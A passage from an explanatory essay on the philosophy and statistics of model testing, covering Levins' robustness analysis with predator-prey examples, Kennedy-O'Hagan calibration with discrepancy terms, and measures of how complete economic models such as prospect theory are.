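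Physicists still face the same difficulty. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recall that in 2014 the BICEP2 team announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe, which others later traced to dust in our galaxy. A mismatch can also arise by chance, even when the theory and the auxiliary assumptions are sound. In 2015 the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, recorded a surplus of photon pairs at a local significance of 3.9 standard deviations, but the surplus disappeared with more data.

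The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (2006) reads Friedman as accepting that no single fact refutes a theory and that many tests apply to whole frameworks. If so, his rule needs to be supplemented by Hausman's, because a failed prediction can show that something in the framework is wrong, but repairing it requires examining the parts. Friedman allowed for this in a footnote, writing that surveys of businesspeople may suggest how to revise a theory whose predictions have failed, though he thought them almost useless as tests.

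### Agreement among false models

Modelers who cannot check an assumption directly can replace it with a different one and see whether the result still holds. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in 1966, arguing that no model of a population can be general, realistic and precise at once. He thought biologists should build several models with different simplifications and trust the conclusions they share. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The philosopher William Wimsatt later extended the idea, under the name robustness analysis, to measurements and experiments. For example, people believe a table is there partly because they can both see and touch it, and the two senses are unlikely to fail in the same way.

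A standard example is a model of insects that eat a crop and the predators that eat the insects. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators, in thousands. In the simplest model, the prey grow at a rate of 1 − 0.1P and the predators at a rate of 0.05V − 0.5. Both rates are zero when there are 10,000 of each. A pesticide that kills both species equally lowers both rates by 0.25. The balance then moves to 7,500 predators and 15,000 prey, so spraying leaves the farmer with more pests.

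The model is crude, which might seem to explain the result. For instance, it lets the prey multiply without limit when there are no predators. A second model slows the prey's growth by 0.01V to allow for crowding. A third removes that limit on the prey but slows the predators' growth by 0.2P because they get in one another's way.

| Model | Prey without and with pesticide | Predators without and with pesticide | Prey per predator |
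|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 10 → 15 | 10 → 7.5 | 1 → 2 |
| Crowded prey | 10 → 15 | 9 → 6 | 1.1 → 2.5 |
| Competing predators | 50 → 45 | 10 → 7.5 | 5 → 6 |

Pesticide increases the number of pests in both of the first two models. The second model drops the false assumption of unlimited growth, so the result does not depend on it. But both models also assume that only food limits the predators, and when the third model changes that assumption, the result reverses.

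Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's models are all false, so their agreement may only reflect an error they share. If scientists knew that one of the models was true, a result common to all of them would have to be true as well. Orzack and Sober also asked what it means for models to be independent, given that biologists usually build new ones by altering old ones.

Levins replied that he had never meant agreement among models to replace observation. The models share a core that biologists have separate reasons to believe, in this case that predators eat prey and that the poison kills both. They differ in the parts that biologists doubt, so their agreement shows that the result does not come from those parts. Michael Weisberg made a more modest claim in 2006, that robustness analysis shows the result follows if the core mechanism is present and nothing else interferes.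 Biologists still have to find out whether the mechanism is present in the real system.

Orzack and Sober are right that agreement can't reveal a shared error. This also weakens the evidence from agreement between climate models that share code, or between AI judges that make the same mistakes. But robustness analysis is more useful as a search for disagreement. The third model shows which assumption the claim about pest numbers depends on. It also shows that a weaker claim still holds, since the number of prey per predator rises in every row. Catches in the Adriatic give this weaker claim some support. Fishing, like the pesticide, kills both predators and prey, and sharks and other predators made up a larger share of the catch during the First World War, when there was less fishing. The mathematician Vito Volterra used an argument of this kind in the 1920s to explain the change.

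### Adding the error to the model

Robustness analysis leaves the error in each model and hopes that the errors differ. Analysts can instead estimate the error with a discrepancy term, like the one added to the straight line for O'Hagan's machine. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan set out the general method in 2001. In its simplest form, it describes each observation as

y = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

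where η is the output of the simplified model for input x, θ stands for its unknown parameters, and δ is the discrepancy term. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding the term when the errors left after fitting form a smooth pattern, as they do around the fertilizer line.

The equation shows why data could not separate the machine's efficiency from the discrepancy. Take any other parameter value θ′ and define a new discrepancy term,

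δ′(x) = δ(x) + η(x, θ) − η(x, θ′).

Then η(x, θ′) + δ′(x) equals η(x, θ) + δ(x) for every x, so the two versions give the same predictions for every possible observation. The table shows this for the machine, whose true efficiency is 0.65.

| Effort | True output | Discrepancy if efficiency is 0.65 | Discrepancy if efficiency is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | −0.12 | +0.18 |
| 4 | 2.17 | −0.43 | +0.17 |
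| 6 | 3.00 | −0.90 | 0.00 |

Analysts still get an estimate of θ because the Bayesian method requires them to specify in advance which discrepancies are plausible. If they assume only that small discrepancies are more likely than large ones, they will favor 0.50 over the true value in this example. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), that initial assumption can permanently influence the parameter estimates.

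Knowing how the machine works helps narrow the range of possible efficiencies. Friction can only waste work, so the discrepancy can't be positive, which rules out an efficiency of 0.50. The efficiency must be at least as high as the ratio of output to effort in every measurement. That ratio is 0.59 at an effort of 2 and 0.647 at an effort of 0.1, so the efficiency must be at least 0.647. Setting an upper limit requires more information, such as how much work friction could plausibly waste at low effort.

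Another source of outside information is a group of similar systems. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) describes a small simulated example with ten individuals, each with its own parameter and its own discrepancy. Sharing information among them reduced the uncertainty about the parameters by 70% on average. Whether this works depends on how the individuals are alike. Ten identical copies of O'Hagan's machine, with the same efficiency and friction, would be no more informative than one machine measured ten times as often.

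Analysts can also define θ as the value that brings the model closest to the data, rather than as the true parameter, which *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) calls a standard approach. For the machine, though, that value is not the real efficiency. This may not matter to someone who only wants predictions, since *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) finds that the Kennedy-O'Hagan method predicts a system's response more reliably than it estimates the parameters. But an engineer who wants to know how the machine would perform with better bearings needs the real efficiency.

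### How much of the predictable variation a theory captures

A discrepancy term corrects a model's predictions, but it does not say whether the original errors were large. In the social sciences that is often hard to judge, because people differ and even a perfect theory would make mistakes. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a scale with two reference points:

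completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best).

Each E is an average prediction error on data not used for fitting. E_naive is the error of a crude guess, and E_best is the error of the best possible prediction from the same inputs. When many people have answered the same questions, a table of the average answer to each question gets very close to this best prediction. Otherwise, researchers approximate it with a flexible machine-learning algorithm. The algorithm may also miss patterns, which would make the model look more complete than it is.

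Their main example is prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. In an experiment in Zurich, 179 students each considered 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes and stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each one. Predicting the lottery's average payoff gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory reduced this to 68.43, close to the 65.58 achieved by the table of average answers, so it captured about 92% of the variation that could be predicted from the lotteries alone. Its remaining error still looks large, but it came mostly from differences between students, which a theory could predict only with information about them. By the same measure, a leading model of how people misjudge randomness was only 14% complete.

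The score depends on which cases the researchers include. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested a model of how people play games they have not seen before. The model was 97% complete for games in which one move is clearly the best reply to an opponent who moves at random, and 68% complete for two other sets of games.

A high score may also reflect flexibility, since a theory that could fit any answers would score 100%. Researchers measure this flexibility by fitting the theory to randomly generated patterns of answers. Their restrictiveness score is 0 if the theory can fit all of them and 1 if it does no better than a crude baseline. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a popular version of prospect theory scores only 0.28 on lotteries with two outcomes. Much of its 92% could therefore come from its adjustable parameters, though the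 theory rules out more when lotteries have more outcomes.

One way to test how much of a model's success comes from fitting is to make predictions without adjusting its parameters. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, did this for the Zurich experiment, using plausible parameter values from earlier research. On lotteries with gains, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, compared with 85% for expected utility and 3% for a theory in which people dislike disappointment. Roughly a third of prospect theory's success on these lotteries therefore came from fitting, a much better result than its low restrictiveness might suggest.

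None of these scores measures how well a model will predict when conditions change, so researchers have to test that separately. The fertilizer line is 99.6% complete for amounts between 0 and 2, and a straight line is about as restrictive as a theory can be, yet outside that range it predicts a large harvest where there is none. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, fitted models to lottery answers from some groups of people and used them to predict the answers of others. Within a single group, machine-learning algorithms usually did slightly better than the economic theories. On new groups, prospect theory's error was mostly between 1.02 and 2.62 times the best achievable, while for one of the algorithms the range was 1.02 to 6.42. The difference almost vanished when all the groups had answered questions about the same lotteries.

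That result partly supports both sides of the older dispute. Hausman could say that a theory with a sensible account of how people value risk is safer in new circumstances than an algorithm without one. Friedman could answer that people don't calculate prospect theory's formulas, just as billiard players don't solve equations, and that the theory's advantage came from predicting well.

Researchers can create new circumstances to test a model instead of waiting for them to arise. In a 2019 study described in the same review, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang tested a simple model of play in which each person assumes that the opponent moves at random. The model had predicted choices in existing experiments very well. They trained an algorithm to recognize games in which the model was likely to fail, used the algorithm to pick 200 new games, and paid people to play them. The model predicted these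 players' choices poorly. The players were not choosing at random, and a different model explained their choices better.
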